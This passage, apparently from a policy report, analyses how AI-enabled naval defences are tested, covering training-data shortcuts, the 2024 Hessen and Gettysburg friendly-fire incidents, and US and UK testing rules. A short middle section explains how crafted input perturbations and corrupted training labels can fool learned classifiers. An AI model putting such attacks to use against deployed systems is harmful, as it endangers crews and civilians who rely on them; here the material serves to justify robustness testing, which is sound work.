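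If every missile in its training data came from the direction of Yemen, the model might also learn to treat that direction as a sign of danger, and it could still score well on similar recordings. Data from exercises carries the same risk, because targets at a test range tend to fly from the same launch sites. Testers can look for such shortcuts by changing one feature at a time, for example by rotating a recorded attack so that it comes from the opposite direction.

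Dstl has staged trials to collect more data. Over five days in 2023, more than 50 cameras and sensors recorded 13 small vessels imitating convoys, attacks and beach landings in the Solent, according to the Royal Navy (2023). In a later five-day trial at Portland Harbour, Dstl and its partners recorded infrared and radar data from navy vessels, ground vehicles and aircraft, according to the UK government's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air* (2025). The government also says the technology should support human decisions rather than replace them.

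Such trials produce huge numbers of images but far fewer independent examples. Frames taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, and pointing 50 cameras at one boat doesn't add any new vessels to the data. If engineers put some frames of a vessel in the training set and others in the test set, the model can score well by memorising that vessel. A fairer test uses only vessels that are absent from the training set. Even 13 correct results on 13 new vessels would be compatible with a failure rate of about 21%.

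Simulation can supply as many attacks as engineers want, but a simulated radar echo may be cleaner than a real one, or contain a regular pattern that real echoes lack. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time on simulated tracks and on the 80% of real tracks that resemble them, but only 60% of the time on the rest. Its accuracy at sea is

0.80 × 98% + 0.20 × 60% = 90.4%

Its error rate has risen from 2% to 9.6%, nearly fivefold. More tests in the same simulator would keep showing 98% accuracy, because the training and test data share the same flaw. An inaccurate simulation of a rule-based defence, as described earlier, gives a wrong estimate of the ship's performance. Here the simulation also affects how the ship's software behaves, because the software is trained on simulated data.

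### Weather, noise and deception

Conditions at sea can change what a sensor receives from the same object. An infrared camera detects differences in heat, so a hull that stands out in the afternoon can almost disappear when it and the sea behind it are equally warm. Fog and spray weaken the image further. Layers of warmer and colder water bend sound, so a submarine can sound different from one day to the next. SensorMAX can run on aircraft, ships and land stations, but a model trained on sounds off Hawaii may be less accurate in the North Atlantic.

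Short trials miss many conditions. If fog occurs on one day in ten and the days are independent, a five-day trial has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of including no fog. The real chance is probably higher, because foggy days tend to cluster. A model trained without examples of fog may also fail without warning, since many classifiers must choose one of their known categories and can give a wrong answer a high score.

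An enemy can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. The chaff that drew fire from USS Jarrett in 1991 deceived a rule-based gun, and decoys can deceive learned components too. Learned components also have a less obvious weakness, which a simple model can illustrate. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 image points by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Random noise that moves each point up or down by 0.1 typically shifts the total by

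0.1 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.1

because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of every change so that they all add up:

0.1 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 10

The chosen changes are no larger than the random noise, but their effect is a hundred times greater. Testing a vulnerable classifier with random noise could therefore make it look robust.

This attack is much harder at sea than on a computer. An enemy cannot set each pixel in a ship's camera image, and any paint, heater or transmitter would have to keep working as the distance and angle changed. The enemy also might not know the model's weights. Simple tricks, such as making a missile fly like an airliner, may be more practical, and they also work against systems that follow written rules.

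An enemy can also learn from how a ship behaves. In the Intelligent Ship project, one program predicted the simulated ship's course using only what an opponent could see. Cooke and Tate report that it did better than standard methods, such as assuming the ship would do what it had done most often. The result may exaggerate the danger, because the ship was following collision-avoidance rules that make any vessel predictable. But the same approach could help an enemy work out which movements trigger a defence.

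### Changed behaviour after retraining

Retraining a model on a new sound can also change how it classifies old ones, and a rise in overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose a model misclassifies 50 of 1,000 test recordings and its replacement misclassifies 40. If the replacement corrects 45 of the old mistakes, its 40 errors consist of five old ones and 35 new ones. If those 35 are all recordings of friendly submarines, the replacement has made a wrong engagement more likely even though overall accuracy rose from 95% to 96%.

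Fast updates make this risk harder to manage. Lockheed Martin lists the steps for SensorMAX as "capture, label, retrain and deploy", with no separate step for testing. The company may check each update during retraining, and a computer could replay a large library of old recordings within minutes. But this check can only find errors on sounds in the library, which will have the fewest recordings of the new sound that prompted the update.

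The label can also be wrong. If a ground operator mistakes a fishing boat for a submarine, retraining spreads that mistake to every aircraft that receives the update. An enemy could try to cause such a mistake by playing recorded submarine noise from a decoy. One sailor's misidentification on Vincennes affected one ship, but a mislabelled sound in a shared model could mislead many crews at once. The crews could not correct the error by comparing results, because they would all be using the same model.

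## Friendly aircraft mistaken for threats, 2024–2026

In 2024 two warships in the Red Sea fired missiles at American aircraft that their crews mistook for Houthi weapons. The German frigate Hessen fired at a drone in February and missed. In December the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one F/A-18 fighter and narrowly missed another. A person decided to fire in each case, and no public account mentions a machine-learning component in either ship's combat system. Both crews misidentified the aircraft because identity data was missing, and an AI classifier would have needed much the same data.

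### Hessen, 26 February 2024

Hessen fired two SM-2 missiles at an American MQ-9 Reaper just after joining Operation Aspides, the European Union's mission to protect merchant ships from Houthi attacks. The ship's radars had picked up the unmanned aircraft heading towards its area, where at least 15 merchant ships were sailing. The aircraft sent no IFF signal, and the captain checked with allied units and command posts before firing.

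Accounts differ on when the frigate Hessen nearly hit a U.S. drone, but 26 February is the most convincing date. Stenzel and Posey's *Analyzing the German Frigate Hessen’s Near-Miss of a U.S. Drone* gives that date and reports that the crew shot down two Houthi drones the next day. Accounts with a later date have probably merged the two events.

Hessen's chain of command ran through an Italian flagship to a headquarters in Larissa, Greece. A separate American-led mission in the same waters had its headquarters in Bahrain. The crew bypassed the flagship, asked the Bahrain headquarters directly, and concluded from the answer that the drone must be hostile. Stenzel and Posey suggest that the staff in Bahrain either did not know about the Reaper or could not reveal a secret mission.

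The head of the German navy called the crew's actions a "textbook solution", which is fair to the crew because they asked before they fired. But if they followed the textbook, the procedure was weak, because it let them take the aircraft's absence from an incomplete list of friendly aircraft as proof that it was an enemy.

There was probably enough time to decide. A Reaper cruises at 170 to 200 miles an hour, or about 80 m/s, so it takes about 21 minutes to cover 100 km. But time to decide does not prevent a wrong engagement if the people deciding cannot reach anyone who has the information they lack.

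The missiles missed because of a second fault. The German military said only that the ship's technicians had found and fixed a technical problem. Stenzel and Posey infer that the fault was in the radar that guides the missiles, which designers had optimised for fast bombers and missiles. The Reaper was slow, and its course parallel to the ship made correct calibration more important.

This fault saved the drone, but it could also have let a real threat through. Stenzel and Posey see hints that another type of missile failed against a Houthi drone the next day, before the crew succeeded with a short-range missile and a gun. They think more frequent live firings could have exposed the problem. The missiles cost $500,000 to over $1 million each, and the German navy had made only a few carefully prepared launches in 30 years.

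### Gettysburg's failing identity systems

The US Navy released its 152-page investigation of the Gettysburg shooting on 4 December 2025, with many conclusions blacked out. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the contributing causes as too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake.

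Gettysburg coordinated missile defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. It had three main electronic ways to recognise a friendly aircraft: Mode 5, an encrypted form of IFF; Link 16, a data link on which each aircraft reports its own identity and position; and the radar-sharing Cooperative Engagement Capability. According to *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's analysis of the released report, all three had known faults when the ship deployed.

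In the week before the shooting, the ship's log recorded an average of 11 Mode 5 failures a day. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes symptoms from the investigation, including old IFF data that stayed on the display, Mode 5 data that did not appear, and IFF data that did not match the shared tracks. IFF failed five more times in the five hours before the shooting. The crew reset it each time but did not report the failures to the group's commanders, whose standing orders required every American ship to have fully working IFF.

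### The night of the shooting

The shooting took place at about 23:25 on 21 December in Greenwich time, which the investigation uses. In the Red Sea it was 02:25 on 22 December, so published dates differ.

Gettysburg lost Link 16 for nearly three hours from about 18:15, around the time Truman's aircraft left for the group's first strike on Houthi positions. Gettysburg's crew had only a couple of printed slides from the strike briefing, and these left out the plan for the defending fighters and the zones where ships and fighters would both be shooting. The Houthis retaliated with missiles and drones sooner than expected, and the group sent some of the strike jets to help with the defence. Air Force Times reports that this surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to object.

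The strike aircraft had landed by 21:51, according to Shukla, but two fighter patrols, the refuelling jets and an E-2D radar aircraft were still flying. Some radio messages about returning aircraft went unacknowledged, and people on Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft was back on the carrier. The return of the strike force may have contributed to this mistake.

The watch in Gettysburg's command centre changed while jets were still returning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault, so they had no reason to distrust a display that showed two F/A-18s as "unknown".

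The E-2D also had radar trouble, and the ship had reduced its main radar's coverage so that its helicopter could land, restoring it only shortly before firing. The ship's reduced coverage may have made the jets look more dangerous. A ship's radar can normally detect an aircraft at 2,000 feet from over 100 km away. If the jets were flying outside the reduced coverage, they would have appeared suddenly at close range, as a sea-skimming missile does.

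At 23:23 the crew detected two approaching tracks. A minute later, they announced by radio that they were engaging the first, and fired an SM-2 in what the captain believed was self-defence. They fired at the second about 40 seconds after that. Air Force Times puts both shots roughly a minute later than these times.

The first jet was flying at 2,000 feet and 300 knots, and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its crew watched the missile climb and assumed it was meant for a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected. The second jet was five nautical miles behind. Its pilot accelerated, and the missile's motor burned out seconds before it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

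### Five minutes without an order

The group operated under "command by negation", which meant Gettysburg could fire without asking permission unless a superior ordered it not to. At 23:25 the group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the crew had taken for an enemy missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who oversaw the fight for the group's commander, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

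This silence did not cause the first shot. The investigation found that the admiral in command should have stopped the second, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). That is a demanding standard, since the admiral would have had about 40 seconds to act. The rest of the delay is harder to excuse, because other friendly aircraft were still flying and the cruiser had fired twice within a minute. The cruiser's own helicopter was also close by, and nobody had warned the helicopter's crew about the first launch.

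### Automatic steps and human decisions

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave an early account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote that Aegis automatically sends an IFF query before any missile launch and will not fire at an aircraft that gives a valid Mode 5 reply. This interlock does not protect a friendly aircraft if Aegis never receives the reply.

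If engineers reversed the rule so that the ship could not fire while its IFF was faulty, a ship with 11 IFF failures a day would be unable to defend itself during each one, and real missiles were approaching that night.

| Step | Who or what carried it out |
|---|---|
| Reducing radar coverage for the helicopter | People |
| Detecting and tracking the jets | The combat system |
| Sending the IFF query before firing | The combat system, according to Station HYPO |
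| Labelling the jets "unknown" | Not clear from public accounts |
| Deciding that they were cruise missiles | People |
| Deciding to fire | The captain |
| Guiding the missiles after launch | The combat system and the missiles |
| Failing to order a ceasefire | The group's commanders and staff |

The investigation found that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent it. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the responsibility, writing that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the group.

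Eyer describes several people who could have stopped the shot. One operator on Gettysburg had received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the radar coverage was reduced. Another recognised the jet from its radar transmissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said over the radio that the aircraft was friendly, but did not insist.

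He wrote this months before the navy released its report, and did not name his sources. The published findings support his account of the reduced radar coverage and the missing Mode 5 data, but do not confirm what he wrote about the individual operators.

### What the navy knew before deployment

Gettysburg had recently finished a long modernisation. According to TWZ, the programme improved the cruisers' Aegis systems and main radars and added a new radar. To save money, the navy had cut each cruiser's crew from about 350 to 45 during the work. WHRO (2025) reports that Gettysburg's full crew returned only 12 to 18 months before it sailed.

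GAO's *Navy Ship Modernization* (2024), published four days before the shooting, records that navy inspectors found several parts of the ship's weapon systems "inoperable or degraded" in January 2024. The navy then fixed several of the problems. In June the ship spent 18 days at sea and shot down a target using its updated software, and in September it deployed. The crew told the auditors they worried most about propulsion and electrical failures.

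The June firing gave little indication of whether the ship would recognise a friendly jet when IFF was failing and part of the radar was switched off.

In its report for the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) also had too little data to judge whether the Baseline 9 versions of Aegis were effective or suitable. The report does not name Gettysburg, but USS Chosin, a cruiser from the same modernisation programme, carries one of these versions. DOT&E describes two tests of Baseline 9 ships that year, which used imitation missiles and simulated attacks on a submarine and a surface ship. The navy expected to finish testing these versions in the 2025 fiscal year, but DOT&E later gave the date as 2027.

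Eyer went further and claimed that the navy's engineers had rushed out the software with serious faults that they did not disclose to the ship. In his account, Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports and reports of radar transmissions could all get stuck in the same part of Aegis. According to TWZ, a navy official later told reporters that the problem connecting Aegis with IFF was "across the board" and not confined to cruisers. This confirms a wider software fault, but not Eyer's claim that engineers knew about it and kept quiet, because the official did not say when the navy had "discovered" it.

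If he is right about the stuck messages, testing each system separately would have made the ship look much safer than it was. Suppose each of the three sources of identity is missing 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three are missing at once 0.1% of the time, or about 86 seconds a day. If one software fault blocks all three, they are all missing for 2.4 hours a day.

Gettysburg also had little time to train with the carrier group. It operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting, and rejoined it in the Red Sea about three days beforehand. One official on the group's staff told investigators that a joint exercise before deployment should have lasted longer than two days, because the ships had no chance to find out what did not work and try something else. The navy had certified Gettysburg, but Eyer claims that its training results would have counted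 as a failure 20 years earlier.

Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the navy had already identified "significant degradation" in the system that lets Gettysburg work with other ships and aircraft, including its identification and tracking functions. No public account describes a test or exercise that combined a failing IFF, a lost data link, reduced radar coverage and a new watch. The test suggested earlier, with the weapons disconnected, could have combined all four.

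### Would more automation have prevented it?

Better automated identification might have caught the error in the Gettysburg case. Eyer argues something similar, that a working Cooperative Engagement Capability would have identified the jet independently. But smarter software might have relied on the same failed inputs and reached the same wrong answer.

The investigation gives the first reading some support. "Multiple data points" should have identified the jets, and the group's lawyer could see friendly symbols at about the time of the shots. The first jet was descending towards a carrier at 154 m/s, about half the speed of a typical subsonic anti-ship missile. A program that compared the label "cruise missile" with the track's speed and height might have warned the crew of the mismatch. The warning would not have been conclusive, because some cruise missiles are slower and many fly high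 for part of their route.

Software could also have stored the earlier IFF reply, if there was one, and linked it to the jet when the radar detected it again. This works only for short gaps in radar tracking, because an aircraft at 300 knots covers five nautical miles a minute. After a few minutes, the reappearing track could be something else.

Aegis already had an automated identity check, and it did not prevent the shots. Investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. An AI classifier would probably also have labelled an unidentified track hostile if it gave no IFF reply during a raid. If the ship had been set to fire automatically on that label, it might also have shot at the third aircraft, which the crew spared for reasons the navy has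 not published.

A simple calculation shows why the crew needed to know that IFF was failing. Suppose that of 1,000 unidentified tracks near the carrier, 900 are friendly aircraft and 100 are missiles, and that missiles never answer an IFF query. If IFF works and misses only one friend in 100, nine friends and 100 missiles stay silent. The chance that a silent track is a missile is

100 / (100 + 9) = 92%

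Now suppose each of the five IFF failures that evening lasted ten minutes. The navy has not published their length, but this would mean that IFF was down for 50 of 300 minutes and missed one friend in six. The chance then falls to

100 / (100 + 150) = 40%

The display looks the same in both cases. Someone who knows about the fault should treat the silence as weak evidence, but someone who has just come on watch and hasn't heard about the fault will take the silence as near proof.

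The false belief that all the aircraft had landed was even more harmful. Suppose the crew thought that only 100 of the 1,000 tracks were friendly. Even allowing for the IFF fault, they would expect 900 silent missiles and about 17 silent friendly aircraft, and so put the chance that a silent track was a missile at 98%. Software that made the same assumption would make the same mistake, however well it handled the IFF data.

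The second reading is therefore more convincing for software that only replaces the crew's judgment with its own, but the first is right about two simpler tools, neither of which needs machine learning. An automatic warning that IFF had failed five times in five hours, displayed until someone acknowledged it, would have reached the new watch. A list of aircraft still in the air would also have reached them if the carrier had sent it by a route that did not depend on Link 16, such as voice radio.

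Automation might have helped Hessen in a different way, by identifying the Reaper without an IFF signal. Stenzel and Posey write that more advanced systems could have done this by comparing the aircraft's electromagnetic signature with a database. Hessen did not have this ability, though its navy had been trying to acquire it since 2006. This is the strongest argument for better identification technology from either incident, because the signature would have been new evidence, independent of the drone's silent transponder and of what Bahrain knew.

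After the Gettysburg shooting, the navy spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. The spending was slightly less than the price of the lost jet, which Business Insider puts at roughly $60 million. The navy has not published a test showing how often the corrected software still fails to recognise friendly aircraft.

### The 2026 losses over Kuwait and near Hormuz

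Friendly fire also destroyed American aircraft in 2026, but on present evidence no automated ship defence was involved. In March three F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait, reportedly by a Kuwaiti fighter. On 4 December an F-16 was shot down near the Strait of Hormuz, reportedly by another American aircraft. Both cases may involve some of the same problems with IFF or shared tracks, but they should not count as errors by a ship's combat system unless investigators find that a ship supplied the wrong identity.

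## Official rules for testing AI-enabled weapons

Before the US Navy fields a ship defence that uses AI, the system has to go through realistic tests, a safety review and a legal review. Some autonomous weapons also need the approval of several of the Pentagon's most senior officials, but most automatic defences on crewed ships do not. The rules describe in detail the kinds of evidence testers must collect but set no maximum rate of wrong engagements.

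### Directive 3000.09 and its exemption

Ashton Carter, then US deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Department of Defense's revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A combat system in supervised automatic mode fits this definition whether it follows written rules or uses a learned component.

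The directive requires developers to check the hardware and software, then test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The tests must show that the weapon works as expected and that failures are unlikely and limited in their effects. They must also show that it finishes each engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else stops or requests instructions from the operator. USS El Paso's Phalanx probably failed to do this in 1989, when it seems to have followed a drone it had already hit. After any software change, testers must repeat earlier tests to check that safety features still work (regression testing).

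Some autonomous weapons also need two senior reviews, according to War on the Rocks, one before the weapon enters the acquisition system and another before anyone uses it. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The head of research joins them for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. All three officials at each review must approve the weapon, unless the deputy defence secretary grants a waiver for urgent military need.

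Most ship defences are exempt from this review. The Department of Defense's 2012 text allowed supervised autonomous weapons to intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" in the "onboard defense of manned platforms". The 2023 text extends this to "onboard and/or networked defense", according to DefenseScoop (2023). The new wording appears to cover a ship that fires at a track supplied by another ship, even if the other ship made a mistake.

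The exemption makes sense for the weapons that existed in 2012. Phalanx and Aegis had been in service for decades, and a crew facing a sea-skimming missile may have no alternative to automatic fire. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision also exempts supervised systems defending uncrewed vehicles, provided they target equipment and not people. The case for this is weaker, because firing by mistake may kill the crew of an aircraft, while wrongly holding fire would lose the navy only an uncrewed boat.

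The exemption from senior review depends on what the weapon defends and whether an operator supervises it, not on the type of software it uses. If the navy replaced Phalanx's three written tests with a neural network, the gun would still be defending a crewed ship under an operator's supervision. It would need new testing, but no senior official would have to review the change.

To qualify for the directive's exemption as operator-supervised, a weapon must be designed to let an operator stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. Against the fastest missiles, an operator probably has too little time to do this. Under a strict reading, testers would therefore have to measure how long real operators take to stop a wrong engagement, and any mode in which they are usually too late would lose the exemption.

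Outsiders can't tell how strictly the Pentagon reads its own rule. As of 2019, no weapon had needed the senior review, according to Breaking Defense. In January 2023, a Pentagon official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons, Human Rights Watch reported. Congress has since required the defence secretary to notify its defence committees within 30 days of any waiver and explain the reasons (*Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*). Exempt weapons need no waiver, so this requirement does not cover them.

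### The overdue update

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year after that. By early December the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force.

The memorandum was meant to speed up the use of AI, and the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought it could lead to a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, welcomed the yearly review but argued that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile. It proposed that the definition explicitly include software that chooses targets and directs other weapons.

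That change would help with the indirect route to automatic firing, in which a learned component labels a track hostile and a written rule then triggers the weapon. Under the CSIS definition, a navy could not treat the labelling software as merely advisory. But on a crewed ship the wider definition would achieve little by itself, because the software and the rule together could still qualify for the exemption from senior review.

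Congress may write some of these rules into law, so that a defence secretary could not change them alone. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write the existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also require weapons to have a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe that returns them to manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. A neural network's inputs and outputs are fairly easy to record, but a readable account of its logic is much harder to produce.

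The most useful proposal for ship defence is a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would include events such as the missile that passed just behind a second F/A-18 in 2024, or a Phalanx burst that landed in empty sea. If officials also recorded the hours that systems spend in automatic mode, they could at last estimate a rate of wrong engagements. The Arms Control Association does not mention any plan to publish the record.

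The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on the operational test office's deputy directors, the availability of its annual reports, and an alternative testing route for selected programmes. The bill text is dated 8 December, when these provisions were not yet law.

### What the testing manual requires

Directive 3000.09 contains no specific testing procedures for AI, according to *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article on the news site NOTUS. Those procedures are in *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) issued on 9 December 2024. Only DOT&E can approve exceptions for the programmes it oversees.

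The manual's strictest requirements concern data, which it separates into four sets of examples. Developers use the first to train a model and the second to adjust it. They share the third with the testers so that both can measure the finished model in the same way. The testers keep the fourth, the independent test set, to themselves. This set must represent real operations, allow for faulty inputs, and include situations unlike those in the training data.

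Secrecy matters because developers who can see the test will fit their model to it, even without meaning to. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a classifier, each right 90% of the time, and tries them all on the same 100 examples. If their errors are independent, the best version will typically score about 95%. The developer would probably choose that version and report its score, although it is no better than the other 19. The same thing can happen slowly if testers reuse one independent test set for every update, so the manual's instruction to keep enlarging the set is sensible.

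These rules have two gaps. First, the independent set must share no "instance" with the other sets, but successive video frames of the same boat count as different instances, so a programme could meet the requirement with near-copies. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, which would expose the problem, but gives this only as an example. Second, the independent set may consist entirely of synthetic data, although testers must record which data are synthetic, so a reader of the full test plan could tell.

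Test plans must also list a model's accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, precision is the share of alerts that are real, and recall is the share of real threats that the model detects. The classifier described earlier, which faced 10 hostile tracks among 10,000, had 99% accuracy and 99% recall but only 9% precision. A program that labelled every track harmless would have a higher accuracy, 99.9%, but a recall of zero. For a ship near friendly aircraft, precision is the most informative of the three measures if the test set has a realistic share of harmless traffic.

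Testers have to identify operating conditions that could push the system beyond its known limits and give those cases priority. One technique the manual mentions is combinatorial testing, which covers combinations of conditions systematically. For example, five conditions, such as weather, traffic, target type, radar setting and the state of the IFF equipment, with four possible values each, produce 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. A well-chosen set of 16 tests can include every possible pair of values from any two conditions.

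This saves a great deal of testing, and many faults need only one or two conditions to appear. But those 16 tests would include only one in 16 of the possible combinations of any four conditions. The crew of USS Gettysburg faced a failing IFF, a lost data link, reduced radar coverage and a recent change of watch on the same night. A plan that covered only pairs could easily have missed that combination, so testers need to add dangerous combinations by hand.

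The manual requires testing of the complete system with its operators, but makes testing the model by itself optional. This is the right priority for a warship, because on USS Vincennes the computers had the correct height and the crew still believed the aircraft was descending. Testers must assess how often the system does something unintended, whether users can predict what it will do, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour in time. For a ship, testers could label a friendly aircraft hostile in a simulator and count how many crews stop the shot. The manual sets no pass mark, so a programme could comply even if it reported that half the crews failed.

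Tests of how well a system survives attack must include attempts to deceive the model or corrupt its training data. Making the small, well-chosen image changes described earlier would be one way to try to deceive the model.

The rules on updates are looser. Test plans must state when and how often a model is retrained, and which tests follow. The programme manager must also decide in advance what will trigger new operational testing after the system enters service. The manual does not set these triggers, so one programme might retest after every retraining and another only when accuracy falls by five percentage points. Somebody would first have to notice that drop at sea, where nobody checks whether the system's outputs are correct. For a system like SensorMAX, which Lockheed Martin says it can retrain in under five minutes, the choice of trigger largely determines whether any independent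 tester examines a new version before a crew uses it.

Once a system is in service, test organisations must support monitoring and help detect data drift, a change that makes incoming data less like the training data. According to the manual, monitoring could include, for example, automatic alerts and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Drift is easier to detect than error, because a computer can detect that the sea looks different without checking whether the system's labels are still right. But an enemy's first use of a new missile might produce far too few unusual echoes to register as drift.

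In 2025 the Pentagon's research and engineering office issued two non-binding guidebooks on developmental testing, one for AI-enabled systems and one for autonomous systems. Developmental testing takes place early, when faults are cheaper to fix. The guidebooks recommend examining the data first, then the model, then the whole system with its users, and continuing to test after delivery. The guidebook on autonomous systems also recommends runtime assurance, in which a simpler program monitors the complex one and overrides it when it approaches a limit. One form would be a blocked firing arc that the neural network cannot change.

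### Generative AI and the argument about reliability

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, or to generative AI such as chatbots. It would normally cover a classifier that sorts radar tracks, but not a decision aid built on a large language model. DOT&E planned to add reinforcement learning and generative AI once testing methods had matured.

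That omission bears on the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that the most advanced AI models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. The government refused to accept limits on how it used Claude, and its lawyers raised a different concern about reliability, that a supplier able to alter its model could weaken a system troops depended on. A federal appeals court accepted this as a security risk in September, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) likewise requires agencies to prevent any company from modifying or disabling such systems without approval. Both concerns are reasonable and compatible, since a model can be unfit for a task and also open to unwanted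 changes, but neither argument includes an error rate for a ship's defences. In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the American and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and "involved" could mean anything from approving each shot to switching on an automatic mode.

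### A smaller test office

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) can reject a test plan and can tell Congress that a weapon is ineffective or that there is too little evidence to judge. By law, a major programme cannot normally move to full production until its operational tests are complete and DOT&E has reported. But DOT&E cannot ban a weapon or stop a fleet from deploying one early. USS Gerald R. Ford had already deployed when DOT&E reported in March 2026 that it still lacked the data to judge the ship's effectiveness.

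In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and stop using contractors. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. If the office still oversees the same number of programmes, each remaining employee has to cover about twice as many. AI adds more work, because someone independent of the developer has to build the hidden test sets and examine updates for as long as a system is in service.

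The Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon's budget request in 2026 would cut the office's funding again, by two-thirds. The Senate draft would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. If Congress accepted both proposals, the office would have to carry out this added legal duty with less money.

The military services' own test organisations run most of the tests, so the cuts do not end operational testing, but the cuts do weaken the check from outside the service that wants the weapon. Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft showed what can happen when the people preparing the evidence already believe the equipment is safe.

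### Speed and evidence

The Pentagon argues for moving faster because crews are under attack now. A spokesperson for its counter-drone task force rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The department reissued the guidance in corrected form in November. The guidance was meant to reform the long approval processes for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

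Past cases give this argument some support. In 1991, the software that corrected Patriot's clock reached Dhahran the day after a Scud killed 28 people there. The updates to Aegis during the Red Sea fighting took about five months, and a slower process would have left ships with older software for longer while the Houthis were firing missiles at them.

Government auditors agree that the Pentagon is too slow, but they point to immature technology. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) examined 104 of the costliest weapon programmes and found that the major ones took an average of over 12 years to deliver a capability. The Pentagon has a faster route meant to take no more than five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. Eight of those 18 were still on that route, and seven of the eight had not yet matured their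 technology. Some of the others had finished without producing anything that troops could use.

GAO recommended that programmes on the fast route start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed. Most of the programmes also reported workforce problems and said they were not replacing acquisition staff who had left. GAO's findings are a warning about haste, though they are not direct evidence about ship defences or AI. If unready technology causes much of the delay, cutting tests will save less time than the Pentagon hopes, and crews will find the faults that the tests would have found.

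How much testing is worth waiting for depends on where the ship is going. Suppose an update would cut the chance that a missile gets through from 10% to 5%, and full testing would take six more months. A ship that faces two missiles a month would meet 12 in that time, and the delay would cost it an average of

12 × 5% = 0.6 hits

For a ship that faces one missile every two years, waiting would lead to an average of only 0.0125 extra hits. If one untested update in ten has a serious fault, and such a fault has a 20% chance of causing a wrong engagement within the six months, fielding the update early would cause an average of 0.02 wrong engagements. If a hit and a wrong engagement are equally bad, the first ship should take the update at once and the second should wait.

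The figures are invented, but they are a reason not to apply one timetable to the whole fleet. An urgent waiver could cover only ships in the danger zone and expire after a few months. It could also cover only changes that help a ship detect missiles, while changes to how it identifies friendly aircraft would still go through the full tests.

### Britain, NATO and legal reviews

Britain's main policy on military AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies to AI across the armed forces, from office software to weapons. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for its use of AI, and riskier projects need higher-level approval. Project teams must show how they have met five principles, which concern the effect on people, clear responsibility, users' understanding of the system,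 the reduction of bias and harm, and reliability.

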